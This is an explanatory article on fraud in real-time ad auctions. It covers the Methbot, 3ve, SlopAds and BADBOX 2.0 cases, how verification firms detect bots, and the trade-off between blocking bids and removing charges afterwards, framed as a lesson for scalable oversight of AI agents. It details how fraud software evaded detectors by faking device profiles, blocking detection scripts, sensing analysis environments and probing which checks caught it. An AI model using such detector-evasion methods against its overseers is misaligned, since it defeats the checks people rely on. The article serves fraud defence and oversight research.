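# What fraud in automated ad auctions teaches about overseeing machine-speed decisions

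## How an automated ad auction works and how it is cheated

In real-time bidding, software sells online advertising by holding a separate auction for each ad space while the web page or app screen around it loads. A page with five ad spaces can set off five auctions, and the next person to open the page sets off five more. Advertisers usually pay by the impression, which is one ad served once.

The first web banner, an ad for AT&T, ran on the site of the magazine *HotWired* in October 1994. At the time, advertisers and website owners made deals directly or through one middleman. Exchanges that auctioned single impressions appeared around 2005, according to Wang, Zhang and Yuan's *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2017). In 2010, three companies from the buying side and three from the selling side started the project that became OpenRTB, the trade's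 common format for messages between buyers and sellers. IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, describes each field of the format in its *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016).

In each auction, software decides whether to spend money based on information that comes mostly from the selling side. This has attracted cheats for well over a decade. It has also created a business for verification firms, which advertisers and others pay to measure whether ads reached people in acceptable places.

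### One page load

When a reader opens an article on a local newspaper's website, each ad space has a tag in the page's code with a web address, which the browser calls to request an ad from the newspaper's ad server. *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising With Signed Transactions* (Pastor, Cuevas and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps that follow. The server may add what the newspaper or a data company knows about the reader, and then look for a campaign that the newspaper has sold directly. If none fits, the server passes the space to a selling platform (a "supply-side platform", or SSP), software that offers publishers' ad space for auction. Some space is sold there in a private sale among invited bidders. The rest goes to the open market, where an ad exchange runs the auction. Often one company is both selling platform and exchange.

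The exchange then sends a bid request, a message describing the site, the placement and the visitor, to a number of buying platforms (the trade's "demand-side platforms", or DSPs). These programs bid on behalf of advertisers, who have already loaded their ads, budgets and target audiences. Each platform compares the request with its campaigns and either returns a price and an ad or declines. Exchanges forward nearly all requests, but only a small fraction draw bids, according to *Less Traffic, Better Outcomes* (Shianifar, Mramor and colleagues, 2026).

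Bidders must meet a deadline, which the exchange can state in the request in milliseconds and which includes the time the messages spend travelling. Google, which runs one of the largest exchanges, allows bidders between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the ad format and type of auction, and leaves late bids out. A bidder that wants traffic at a given location should miss the deadline on no more than 2% of requests, according to *Testing and Releasing Your Application*, Google's guide for companies that build bidding software. Google says that sending a request and receiving a bid typically takes around 100 milliseconds. Pastor and colleagues put the auction at under 300 milliseconds on most exchanges, and the whole process, from the browser's call to the ad's arrival, at under a second.

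The highest bid normally wins. In a first-price auction the winner pays what it bid, while in a second-price auction it pays roughly what the runner-up offered. Prices are per thousand impressions, so at a winning price of $5, one ad costs half a cent. The exchange sends the winner a win notice, and the ad's address passes back along the chain to the reader's browser. The browser then fetches the ad from the advertiser's server, which counts an impression. OpenRTB separates the win notice from the billing notice, which prompts the buyer to record the money as spent. Each exchange has its own rule for when to send the billing notice, such as when the ad reaches the device or when enough of it has appeared on screen.

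The newspaper then receives less than the half cent, because it shares the money with the companies in between. Google's exchange keeps 20% of each transaction, here a tenth of a cent. In a ruling excerpted by Tech Policy Press, US federal judge Leonie Brinkema treated Google's ability to hold that rate while other exchanges cut theirs as a sign of monopoly power. Buying platforms commonly take a percentage as well, and verification firms charge by volume. DoubleVerify's *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $748 million and a volume of 9.5 trillion measured transactions, which works out to about eight cents per thousand.

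Any program that loads the page and fetches the ad will produce the same sequence of messages and the same bill as the woman did.

### What a bid request contains

A bid request can be very detailed. The site section can include the site's name and domain, the page's address, the page that led there and the subject matter. The placement section covers the ad space's size and position on the screen and, for video, the kind of player and whether the ad starts automatically. Other sections describe the device, its location and the user. The user section often includes an identifier that lets the buying platform recognise someone it has encountered before. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) explains that this identifier often comes from matching the exchange's cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, with the buying platform's own.

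Exchanges keep adding to the list. Since August 2025 Google has added fields for a device's remaining battery charge and free disk space, and in July 2026 it added fields for how far a visitor has scrolled and the coordinates of the ad space on the page.

OpenRTB version 2.5 requires only an identifier for the bid request and a description of at least one impression. Details of the site, device and user are "recommended", and the publisher may use an alias for the site's name. IAB Tech Lab defines the user section as describing the "human user of the device", but a seller can fill it in just as easily for a program.

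Some of the values in a bid request come from the exchange's own code. Google's software inside mobile apps, for instance, counts a user's earlier clicks. Most of the rest come from the seller, and the exchange passes them on. Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for sellers*, for example, lists fields for the seller to fill in. Pastor and colleagues conclude that one company in the chain cannot check whether the information another passes to it is true. They had reason to put this strongly, because they were proposing a system of digital signatures to fix the problem. Buyers do have some partial checks, such as ads.txt, a public file on a website that lists the accounts allowed to sell its ad space.

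When a buying platform bids, its server communicates with the exchange's server and has no direct access to the visitor's browser. The advertiser's side first deals with the browser directly when the browser fetches the ad, after the auction has ended.

### Three ways to cheat

The simplest fraud is a false visitor. Suppose a site owner runs a program, called a bot, that opens 400 pages of the site an hour and scrolls a little on each. With five ad spaces to a page, the bot generates 2,000 impressions an hour. At $2 per thousand impressions, that brings in $4 an hour, and a thousand copies of the bot bring in $4,000, before the middlemen take their share. The owner can also buy visits from one of the many companies that sell "traffic", and may not ask how the seller produces them. Bots can run outside data centres too. Pastor and colleagues describe malicious software that makes hidden visits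 to websites from an ordinary person's browser.

Domain spoofing means offering ad space under the name of a website it does not belong to. Suppose the owner of an obscure quiz site sends out bid requests with a national newspaper's domain in the site field. An advertiser whose campaign is restricted to national newspapers bids $10 per thousand impressions for space that would fetch 50 cents under its real name. The ad runs on the quiz site and the newspaper gets nothing. In some cases there is hardly a site at all, because the fraudster also controls the browser and has it send requests in the name of a domain with expensive ad space.

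In the third kind of cheating, the visitor and the site are genuine, but the description of the ad space is false. For example, a recipe site offers space for a video ad that will play with sound before a film the visitor has chosen to watch, but the ad plays silently in a small box in the corner while the visitor reads. In cruder versions, the ad loads into a frame one pixel wide or under a stack of other ads. Misdescribed placement is the hardest of the three to prove as fraud, because a careless publisher who picks the wrong code for a video player sends the same false data as a dishonest one.

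Estimates of the losses from this fraud vary widely. Pastor and colleagues cite 5% to 19% of online advertising revenue. DoubleVerify, which sells fraud protection and so has an interest in high estimates, quotes a Juniper Research forecast of $172 billion in worldwide losses by 2028. Nobody can count the fraud that detectors miss, so none of these figures deserves much weight.

### Why "invalid" is wider than "fraudulent"

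Verification firms mostly report invalid traffic rather than fraud. Invalid traffic is ad activity that should not count as an audience, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. The working definition comes from the Media Rating Council, the US industry body that audits and accredits audience measurement. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) includes any traffic that "does not meet certain quality or completeness criteria".

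The Council divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to find. Routine checks catch general invalid traffic, for example by using lists of known bots and of data-centre addresses that consistently produce bad traffic. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, corroboration from several sources or substantial human work. Examples include hijacked devices, false domains and deliberately hidden ads. Once investigators have worked out how to recognise a scheme and the industry has put its addresses on a common list, the Council may reclassify the traffic as general.

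Intent plays no part in that division, and both categories include innocent traffic. General invalid traffic includes visits by crawlers, the programs search engines use to read web pages, even when they are openly identified as crawlers. It also includes pages that a browser loads in advance to save time but the reader never opens. Sophisticated invalid traffic includes accidental clicks and the automated tools that companies use to test their own sites. Human activity can also be invalid, as when workers in a click farm are paid to click on ads all day. People in an openly disclosed reward scheme may do something that looks rather similar and still count as valid traffic.

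The invalid-traffic percentages that verification firms publish do not show whether a site's owner is committing fraud. A site with 8% invalid traffic may have a fraudulent owner, or it may simply be popular with crawlers. An advertiser deciding whether to pay can ignore the difference, since neither a crawler nor a click farm will buy the product, but an investigator deciding whom to cut off needs to know which it is.

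### Why people cannot review each decision

DoubleVerify says in *Fighting Fraud on All Fronts*, a page for its customers, that it analyses more than 20 billion display and video impressions a day. Reviewing 20 billion impressions by hand, at one second each, would take about 694,000 people working eight-hour days without breaks. The company had 1,231 full-time employees at the end of 2025, who together could review roughly one impression in 560 if they did nothing else. Human review would also cost too much. At that speed a reviewer would get through 3,600 impressions an hour, for which DoubleVerify earns, on average, about 28 cents.

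There are also more bidding decisions than impressions, because each impression is an auction that somebody has already won. The exchange platform that Shianifar and colleagues studied handles over 20 billion requests a day by itself. If it sent each request to only ten buying platforms, those platforms would make 200 billion decisions a day about whether to bid. A person needs around a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, which is longer than some bidders get for the entire decision.

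Auctions are too fast and too numerous for people to read the bid requests one by one, but reviewers would do badly even if there were enough of them and the auction could wait. A reviewer looking at the quiz site's bid request would see the name of a national newspaper, which is all the bidding software receives. To catch the lie, the reviewer would need evidence that the seller did not write, such as the newspaper's own list of authorised sellers or a record of where the ad really appeared.

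So people oversee these decisions indirectly. DoubleVerify's fraud laboratory combines manual review with machine learning to identify more than 16 million active fraudulent device signatures a day, and software then applies such findings to impressions that no person reviews. Even this work is often too slow for the auction, and the Media Rating Council accepts that detecting sophisticated invalid traffic may take too long to do in real time.

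People who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps with little or no human approval of each, face a similar shortage of attention. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let limited human attention supervise AI work too fast, too large or too hard to check directly. The ad market has been trying to do something like this for more than a decade, with money at stake and opponents who adapt to every check. Its record offers evidence about which checks still worked when decisions came too fast for people to review.

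## Recognising bots among the people who see ads

Verification firms look for false visitors in four main ways, each more expensive than the last. Checking a visitor's network address against a list costs almost nothing, while taking apart malicious software can occupy several companies for months. Two frauds that ended in US criminal cases show what each method can and can't detect. Methbot ran on rented servers until 2016, and 3ve (pronounced "Eve") ran until 2018, largely on home computers that its operators had infected.

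### Lists of known bots and data-centre addresses

Every visit to a web page comes with an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, and a user agent, a line of text giving the browser's name and version. Honest crawlers identify themselves in the user agent. An address in a commercial data centre is suspicious, since few people browse from one. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an anti-fraud body set up by the ad industry, and IAB Tech Lab provide a shared list of data-centre addresses. IAB, the trade association for online advertising, pointed its members to the list after the news about Methbot.

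Any program can send Chrome's user agent, so checking the user agent catches only bots whose operators declare them or don't bother to disguise them. IP addresses are harder to fake, but the operators of Methbot and 3ve faked them in three ways. They put false names in the address registries, sent their traffic through infected home computers, and hijacked blocks of companies' addresses by interfering with the system that routes traffic between networks.

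Lists of infected computers also go out of date quickly. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and White Ops, the verification firm that had exposed Methbot, reports that 3ve's main network had about 700,000 infected machines at any time and that a third of their addresses changed every four weeks. If that rate held, half of a perfect list would be wrong within about seven weeks, and some of the wrong entries would belong to households that had simply been assigned an infected machine's old address. Even a correct entry can exclude real views, because the owner of an infected computer uses it too. The Media Rating Council tells measurement firms to filter out the bot's activity but to try to keep the owner's.

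### Consistency checks on the browser and device

For a consistency check, the verification firm needs its own code in the visitor's browser, usually a script that arrives with the ad. The script reads details such as the browser's version, the screen size, the number of processor cores and the sound hardware, and the firm looks for combinations that no real device would produce. A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome on a Windows laptop but has no screen is probably a server. The script can also record how the mouse moves and how the page scrolls.

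3ve's operators prepared for detection scripts. Every few minutes, each infected computer requested instructions from a control server, which sent a page to visit and a false browser profile, including a user agent, a screen resolution and sound settings. The malicious software then replaced some of the browser's own functions, so that a script checking the number of processor cores received the number in the profile. It also simulated mouse movements and scrolling. Finally, it checked every web address on the page against a pattern for White Ops' detection script and blocked any match from loading.

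A script that never reports back is only a weak sign of a bot, because ad blockers and bad connections have the same effect. Methbot's tampering was a clearer sign. Jason Shaw, who ran the fraud laboratory at Integral Ad Science, a rival of White Ops, wrote that his firm had not measured a single Methbot impression as visible on screen, even though the bots clicked and moved the mouse.

Once fraudsters find out about a consistency check, they can correct the value that gave them away, sometimes within days. Google and White Ops therefore left some technical information out of their public account, and the Media Rating Council expects firms to wait a while after detecting sophisticated invalid traffic before removing it from the count, so that fraudsters cannot easily work out which check caught them.

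### Patterns across many visits

One person opening an article at three in the morning and clicking on an ad looks normal, so a firm needs records of many visits, preferably across many sites, to notice that ten thousand people are doing it at identical intervals. The simplest suspicious pattern is a lot of traffic for one ad coming from one IP address.

Fraudsters try to avoid detection by spreading their traffic out and making it irregular. Methbot had more than 765,000 IP addresses for about 2,000 servers, or some 380 each, so one server could pass for a few hundred households. Its bots clicked a random number of times and stopped some videos halfway. 3ve's main program ran fully only in countries where real readers of the copied sites were likely to live, such as the United States, Canada and the UK. It visited genuine websites between fake pages, probably to collect their cookies and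 blend in.

Statistical detection should stay effective longer than simpler checks. A fraudster can change a user agent in a minute but still has to produce many impressions to earn much, and that volume has to show up somewhere in the data. Detection is weaker against small operations. When Google and White Ops first found 3ve, it looked like an ordinary bot with little effect on the industry. Even when statistical detection finds an odd pattern, someone still has to work out the cause.

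### Taking the malicious software apart

The most expensive method is to obtain the fraudsters' program, run it on a monitored computer and record the instructions it receives. This can reveal the control servers, the list of sites to fake and the program's disguises, none of which appear in a log of visits.

Getting the program to run is the hard part. Google and White Ops obtained samples of 3ve's software from the security firms Proofpoint and Malwarebytes, but the samples did nothing. The program first checked the computer's running processes, hardware, username and IP address for signs of an analyst. It also accepted commands only on certain internet providers' connections in certain places. One version would sleep forever if it detected anything suspicious. Another contained a long list of cryptocurrency-mining websites unrelated to the fraud, which the investigators believed was there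 to waste their time.

An investigation's findings stay accurate until the operators rebuild, which they can do quickly if they are still free and have money. 3ve's operators changed their code after each surge in activity.

### Methbot

From September 2014 to December 2016, a Russian national named Aleksandr Zhukov ran Media Methane, which appeared to be an advertising network. Other networks paid it to place ads, mostly video, on websites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* describes how Zhukov's group instead used rented servers in Dallas and Amsterdam to load real ads onto blank pages, which it passed off as pages belonging to more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*. The group made the servers appear to have screens and mice, get past the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and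 appear to be logged in to Facebook.

Data-centre addresses would have exposed the bots, so Zhukov leased addresses and registered them under the names of large American internet providers. These false records got Methbot past the lists. Krebs on Security (2016), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reproduced one that named AT&T as the holder but gave as its contact a Gmail address containing the nickname "adw0rd". Krebs traced the nickname to a programmer on a Russian forum, in a discussion that mentioned two unusual tools White Ops had found in connection with Methbot. Two years later, US prosecutors indicted eight people, including a man with the programmer's name.

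White Ops made the operation public in December 2016 and released the full list of more than 570,000 addresses it had found, which any company could block. Bulgarian police did not arrest Zhukov, one of the people behind the operation, until November 2018. A Brooklyn jury convicted him in May 2021 after a three-week trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*. That November the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

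### 3ve

Google and White Ops noticed 3ve while assessing the damage from Methbot. In 2017 it grew to at least 3 billion bid requests a day. Part of it resembled Methbot, with browsers in data centres and IP addresses that belonged to others. The more advanced part ran a hidden browser on infected computers without their owners noticing. According to *3ve*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the infected computers in the data-centre scheme only relayed requests, while those in the other scheme did the browsing themselves.

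The investigators linked the traffic to its source by matching the bots' behaviour with samples of two known families of malicious software, Kovter and Boaxxe. Blocking the traffic would have shown the operators which machines to replace, because their control servers checked whether security companies had flagged an infected computer. Instead, Google and White Ops secretly assembled a group of companies and watched 3ve for months while protecting their own customers. The drawback is that buyers without that protection presumably kept paying for bot traffic in the meantime.

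In October 2018 Malaysian police arrested Sergey Ovsyannikov, one of the leaders. The FBI then took control of 31 internet domains, so that infected computers seeking instructions reached harmless servers, and searched 89 servers for evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. Bid requests from 3ve were close to zero within 18 hours after the operation began. Ovsyannikov and a second man pleaded guilty. A third was still at large in May 2022, when Switzerland handed over $15.1 million from the scheme's bank accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*. That is about half of the $29 million businesses had paid for the fake views.

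### What the frauds really earned

White Ops estimated in 2016 that Methbot was taking $3 million to $5 million a day. After the trial, prosecutors put the loss from the whole 27-month scheme at a little over $7 million. At the rate White Ops estimated, Methbot would have taken that much in less than three days.

White Ops estimated Methbot's revenue at $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day without observing any payments. It multiplied the number of video impressions it thought Methbot could produce in a day by an average price of $13 per thousand. At that price, the range corresponds to 200 million to 400 million impressions a day and assumes that all of them were sold.

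The two numbers measure slightly different things. The estimate is of Methbot's capacity at its height, while prosecutors count only what they can prove. According to the court case, Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds and his share came to a little over $4.8 million, which puts the total at around $6.4 million. Even one month at the lower estimated rate would have brought in $90 million. Zhukov may have had accounts that nobody found, but they would have had to hold a great deal of money to close the gap.

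Shaw had pointed to the most likely reason within days of the announcement. Most ad space offered in auctions goes unsold, especially the poor space that bots tend to produce, and his firm's records showed that Methbot had offered far more than it sold. Its addresses accounted for less than 0.03% of the impressions his firm measured. Shaw worked for a competitor and had reason to play down the discovery, but his guess that the fraudsters had probably earned back the $4 million their addresses were worth, and had not taken $1 billion, fits the court's figure well.

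Google and White Ops were more careful with 3ve. They reported bid requests and warned that an increase in requests did not necessarily mean advertisers paid more. The warning was sensible, because if all 3 billion daily requests had sold at Methbot's price of $13 per thousand, 3ve would have made $39 million a day, more than prosecutors attributed to its infected-computer scheme over nearly three years.

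Verification firms are well placed to count bid requests but not to follow payments. They also gain customers when fraud looks large, so they have no business incentive to correct overestimates. Until payment records turn up, their dollar figures are best read as a measure of attempted fraud. Court figures understate fraud because they cover only the schemes that prosecutors charged.

### SlopAds and BADBOX 2.0

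White Ops is now called HUMAN, and its researchers have since found operations comparable in volume to 3ve. *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (Abel, Kaye and colleagues, September 2025) described SlopAds, a set of 224 Android apps downloaded more than 38 million times from Google's app store. At its peak, SlopAds sent 2.3 billion bid requests a day. The apps opened invisible browser windows on the phone, loaded game and news sites that the fraudsters owned, and clicked on the ads there.

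SlopAds hid its fraud from investigators by checking how each user had come to install one of its apps. If they had found the app in the store, as a researcher would, it worked as advertised and did nothing else. If they had clicked on one of the fraudsters' own ads, it downloaded the fraud program in pieces, hidden inside four image files. It also checked for debugging tools and for signs that the phone was a simulation.

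HUMAN found it through statistical anomalies in its traffic data, which led the researchers to websites promoting the apps. Those sites led to a shared control server and more than 300 related domains. Google removed the apps from its store and set Android's built-in protection to warn people who still had them. The fraudsters were still trying to upload new apps while the researchers wrote their report.

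BADBOX 2.0 is harder to remove because the malicious software often came pre-installed on cheap, off-brand devices such as TV boxes. HUMAN found it by following the people and software behind BADBOX, an earlier operation it had exposed in 2023. *BADBOX 2.0* (Sell, 2025) announced the discovery in March 2025 and put the count at over a million devices. By July it was over 10 million, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), which announced a lawsuit in New York against the operators.

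The operators lived in countries that would not extradite them, so HUMAN tried to make the fraud unprofitable instead. According to HUMAN's *Satori Perspectives* (2025), the firm began blocking the fake traffic in 2024, the operators changed their methods within a few weeks, HUMAN blocked them again, and they eventually gave up on ad fraud. They also made money by selling access to the infected devices. Criminals can rent these connections to look like ordinary households, which makes address lists unreliable.

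The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, cut off nearly 500,000 devices from their controllers by taking over some of the domains the devices contacted. HUMAN described this as almost half of the affected devices, but it is less than 5% of Google's later count.

In January 2026 the people who controlled Kimwolf, another network of more than 2 million infected devices, shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. The FBI and Google were still looking for BADBOX 2.0's operators, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Mobile fraud shows little sign of slowing down. In August, MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026) reported that advertising executives were pressing Apple, Google and Microsoft to do more about it in their app stores.

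### When the bot works for a customer

All four methods look for automation, on the assumption that an automated visitor is worth nothing to an advertiser. That was nearly always right for crawlers and botnets, but an AI assistant that someone has sent to find running shoes may well buy them.

How the assistant looks to a detector depends on where it runs. If it runs on its maker's servers, it has a data-centre address and will probably fail the simplest check. The Media Rating Council's rules make an exception for legitimate browsing through a virtual machine, a computer simulated on a server, but the exception dates from 2020, when it was safe to assume that a person was watching the screen. If the assistant runs in the customer's own browser, the address, cookies and device are all genuine, so a consistency check will find nothing false, and only the behaviour looks automated. The Council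 counts automated browsing on an ordinary person's device as sophisticated invalid traffic, but its examples are hijacked machines and people rewarded for letting software run.

The old rule still makes sense for billing, because advertisers pay for human attention and an ad that loads while an assistant reads the price table gets none. But someone who uses the same verdict to block a visitor, or to drop a website for having too many bots, may be turning customers away.

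Assistants also make real fraud harder to pick out. Suppose a site gets a million visits, 10,000 of them from fraudulent bots, and a detector flags 90% of automated visits and 0.1% of human ones. It flags 9,000 bot visits and 990 human visits, so about nine flags in ten are correct. If assistants make 50,000 of the human visits instead, the detector flags 45,000 of those as well, and only about one flag in six is for a fraudulent visit, although the detector's accuracy on automated and human visits hasn't changed.

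The advertising industry already has part of an answer. The Media Rating Council encourages measurement firms to report invalid traffic separately when it comes from bots that identify themselves and have the publisher's permission. The Council meant this category for bots that measure audiences or check pages for unsuitable content, but it could also include shopping assistants that identify themselves. The Council also asks firms to separate a person's browsing from a program's on an infected computer, and those rules might help too.

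A declaration is only useful if it is hard to forge, because otherwise any botnet could claim to be an assistant. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on letting automated visitors sign their requests cryptographically. The ad industry is less settled. In his October 2026 MediaPost commentary, *Will We Permit Malicious Bots To Roam The Agentic Ad Ecosystem?*, Dave Morgan wondered whether the industry does not know how to get rid of bad bots or does not want to.

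A signature would show which company runs an assistant, but not why the assistant is visiting. The owner of a quiz site could use a genuine, signed assistant to read his own pages all day.

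## Blocking before the bid or removing the charge afterwards

Once a verification firm has decided that a visitor is a bot, the advertiser's buying platform can decline to bid, which the trade calls pre-bid filtering. Alternatively, the ad can run and the firm can leave the impression out of the count, so that the advertiser does not pay for it or gets a refund. The trade calls this post-serve detection. Most advertisers would rather not buy the bad impression at all, but the Media Rating Council requires firms to correct the count afterwards and advises caution about refusing to bid.

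### Looking up a visitor before the bid

A lookup depends on data from ads that have already run. Verification firms place code on web pages and inside ads, and record the IP addresses, user agents and device identifiers of visitors their detectors judge invalid. They compile these into files or databases for the buying and selling platforms. According to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), firms update the files every several minutes and the databases in close to real time.

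When a bid request comes in, the platform compares its details with the file or queries the database. A platform that uses HUMAN's MediaGuard service sends it selected fields or the whole request and gets back a prediction of whether the visitor is invalid. The platform might then drop every request MediaGuard flags. *Explaining pre-bid filtering* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the trade news site PPC Land, reports that most answers take 10 milliseconds or less, which fits even the 80-millisecond deadline Google sets for some bidders. Selling platforms can run the same check before they offer the space.

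HUMAN's *MediaGuard Overview* describes the service as a predictive model based on reputation data. Its prediction depends on how visitors with the same address or device behaved earlier, so a computer that criminals infected this morning still has a clean record.

### Examining the ad after delivery

For post-serve detection, the advertiser's ad server wraps each ad in the verification firm's script before the campaign starts. When the buying platform wins an auction, the browser receives the wrapped ad and loads the script first. The script reads the full page address, the IP address, the user agent and the ad's position (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining post-bid verification*). Usually it records what it finds and the ad appears. Advertisers can also set it to suppress an ad that fails the check, but by then they have in effect bought the space.

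The script can use better evidence than the bidder had. DoubleVerify found that in more than a third of auctions on article pages of the 100 largest US news publishers, the buyer received the site's domain but not the page's address. Once the ad is in the browser, the script can also run consistency checks.

The firm then classifies each impression. The Media Rating Council requires accredited firms to remove all known general invalid traffic, and gives them 14 days after a campaign ends to adjust the numbers for sophisticated invalid traffic. When a firm finishes a new filter, it normally has to run it over at least the previous 14 days of data and tell buyers and sellers if earlier reports were materially wrong.

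The firm sometimes has too little information to judge an impression. In the Council's example, a firm that measures 100 ads and can judge 85 of them has to report a "decision rate" of 85% and list the other 15 as unknown. If firms could count unknowns as valid, a fraudster could pass the check by blocking the script, as 3ve's operators did.

Removing an impression from the count does not by itself change what the advertiser pays. Google does both the counting and the billing on its own platforms, so it can filter invalid clicks out of its logs and not charge for them. If it finds invalid activity on search ads after sending an invoice, it credits a later one, according to PPC Land. An outside verification firm cannot adjust the advertiser's bill for the ads. DoubleVerify (2025) says it removes invalid impressions from its own billable totals, and the advertiser then has to reconcile the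 list with its buying platform.

### How a refusal gives the method away

The Council's 2020 standard required removal afterwards but left blocking optional. The Council restated this position in April 2025, after the research firm Adalytics reported that advertisers had been paying for ads served to bots that openly identified themselves. It said its standards discourage blocking in several instances, mainly because blocking lets cheats see what the detector has caught.

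A bot operator who suspects that detectors recognise his software by its user agent can send 10,000 requests with the old user agent and 10,000 with a new one, keeping everything else the same. He can't learn anything from a single refusal, because most requests go unsold anyway. But if the old user agent gets 50 ads and the new one gets 500, he knows within minutes that his suspicion was right. He can then test the screen size, then the timing. The Council calls this A-B testing. It considers the risk greater when a selling platform relies on a single verification firm, presumably because every refusal then comes from the same detector.

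If the firm removes the impressions afterwards instead, both groups of bots get about 500 ads. The operator learns of the problem when his payments shrink, but cannot easily tell which visits caused it. The Council makes this harder by having firms report sophisticated invalid traffic as one total for a whole campaign.

Buying platforms can reveal even more by explaining a refusal. OpenRTB lets a bidder attach a reason code when it declines, and Criteo's list for bidders on its exchange, *Buyer No-bid Response / Reason*, includes "Known Web Spider", "Suspected non-human traffic" and an entry for data-centre addresses. The trade publication AdExchanger described the codes as feedback that helps sellers understand why buyers rejected their ad space. An honest publisher can use that feedback to fix a fault, but a bot operator posing as a publisher can use it to learn why its traffic was rejected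 without having to experiment.

HUMAN's *Best Practices (MediaGuard)* tells platforms not to reveal any of its predictions to outsiders, because fraudsters want to reverse-engineer its tools. Yet in October 2026 HUMAN launched a product that gives platforms written reasons for its classifications, which they can pass on to buyers and sellers (Rijo, 2026, *OpenX is first platform to adopt HUMAN Security's ad verification suite*). HUMAN did not publish an example, so it is hard to judge how much these reasons would help a fraudster.

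The Council also objects that blocking hides bad sites. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 visits to a quiz site come from bots, and a filter stops 90% of them. Then 40 bot visits remain out of about 640, so the verification firm's report shows roughly 6% invalid traffic instead of 40%. An advertiser reading the report would have little reason to drop the site.

HUMAN's fight with the BADBOX 2.0 operators gives some support to both sides. Blocking prompted the operators to change their methods, much as the Council would predict, but it also cost them money, and the lost money seems to have mattered more in the end.

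The Council's argument is much weaker for bots that identify themselves, since they aren't trying to avoid detection. The Council accepts that platforms can apply the public lists of known bots and data centres themselves with minimal risk. But it worries that a verification firm's verdict often combines those lists with secret signals, so an operator could use even a declared bot to probe for those signals. However, HUMAN labels requests as general or sophisticated invalid traffic, so a platform could refuse the general kind and let the sophisticated kind through for removal later.

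### Marking a request invalid and filling it anyway

The 2020 standard describes a middle course. The firm marks a request as invalid before the auction ends, but the platform still serves an ad, and the firm then leaves the impression out of the count. The bot operator gets an ad as usual and so doesn't learn that the request was flagged, while the buyer can still see how much invalid traffic each site produced. The Council suggested in 2025 that this practice might account for a large majority of the cases Adalytics had found.

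AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* quotes a bot-detection specialist who suggested that The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, might be showing its own ads to known bots. That would let it run its code in the bots' browsers and learn to recognise similar bots, without any client paying for the ads.

Filling the request is harder to defend when the ad belongs to a paying customer. A former employee of Integral Ad Science told AdExchanger that verification firms would need to disclose such tests in their contracts and, as far as the employee knew, did not. The same bot specialist doubted that training could explain why firms kept missing well-known bots for more than three years. The middle course also depends on someone removing the charge afterwards; otherwise the advertiser pays for an ad shown to a bot.

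### What blocking saves

The case for blocking rests mainly on how unreliable it is to remove the charge afterwards. An advertiser that bought a fraudulent impression has to compare lists, raise a dispute and wait, while one that never bought it has nothing to claim back. Ad buyers told The Wall Street Journal that they rarely ask for refunds because verification firms report such low bot rates. DoubleVerify quoted that passage in its rebuttal of the Journal's article and did not dispute it.

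A refund may also be incomplete. Jay Friedman, chief executive of the agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that verification firms would return their own fees, but that this would not cover the cost of the ads, the data "and everything else".

Disputes also do little to warn other buyers, because an exchange normally sees only the ones filed with itself, so a seller with complaints on one exchange can look clean on another. Rijo (2026) reports in *Pixalate flags apps and sites hit by ad fraud clawbacks* that the verification firm Pixalate began in October 2026 to label apps and websites that had drawn disputes in the previous 12 months. The label shows how many of those months had a dispute, and it disappears after a year without one.

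A correction that arrives two weeks after a campaign ends does little if the fraudster has already taken the money and closed the account. The loss then falls on one of the companies between the advertiser and the fraudster. The Council acknowledges this argument, listing "assurance of demonetization" among the reasons the industry wants blocking, along with saving budgets and reducing carbon emissions.

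Late corrections can also distort the bidding. Many buying platforms adjust their bids automatically based on which ads get results. If bots click on ads in the morning, the software may buy more of the same traffic in the afternoon, long before anyone removes the clicks from a report. The Council tells firms to keep general invalid traffic out of targeting and goal setting where possible, but that only helps if they identify it in time.

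Blocking seems to work well against bots that identify themselves. DoubleVerify says that with its filter switched on, such bots account for less than 0.03% of automated ad purchases, a reduction of 75% to 98% depending on the client's settings. These figures come from a company defending its product, and they exclude bots that hide what they are. The Council thinks blocking and later removal can be "particularly effective" together.

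### Who labels and who decides

Whether an advertiser prefers to block bids or remove charges afterwards, the verification firm usually supplies only a label. HUMAN sends its verdicts to buying and selling platforms, and DoubleVerify also sends its own to platforms, but neither firm can stop a platform from bidding. Advertisers can turn on DoubleVerify's filter through their buying platform.

The platform also chooses which of the IP address, user agent and device identifier to look up, if any. Sellers may leave out the IP address and user agent, since OpenRTB only recommends them. HUMAN's *Perform a lookup request* marks some details as critical for detection but technically optional, so a platform can leave them out as well. If the user agent isn't checked, a bot that identifies itself there will get through unless its address or device is already on a list.

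In 2025 a source on the buying side told AdExchanger that The Trade Desk's software could not reject an impression because of its user agent. Yet the platform's menu described Integral Ad Science's filter as working "at the URL, app, IP and user-agent level". An advertiser reading this would reasonably have assumed that somebody was checking for bots that identify themselves. DoubleVerify acknowledged at the time that some buying platforms did not allow user-agent lookups before the bid.

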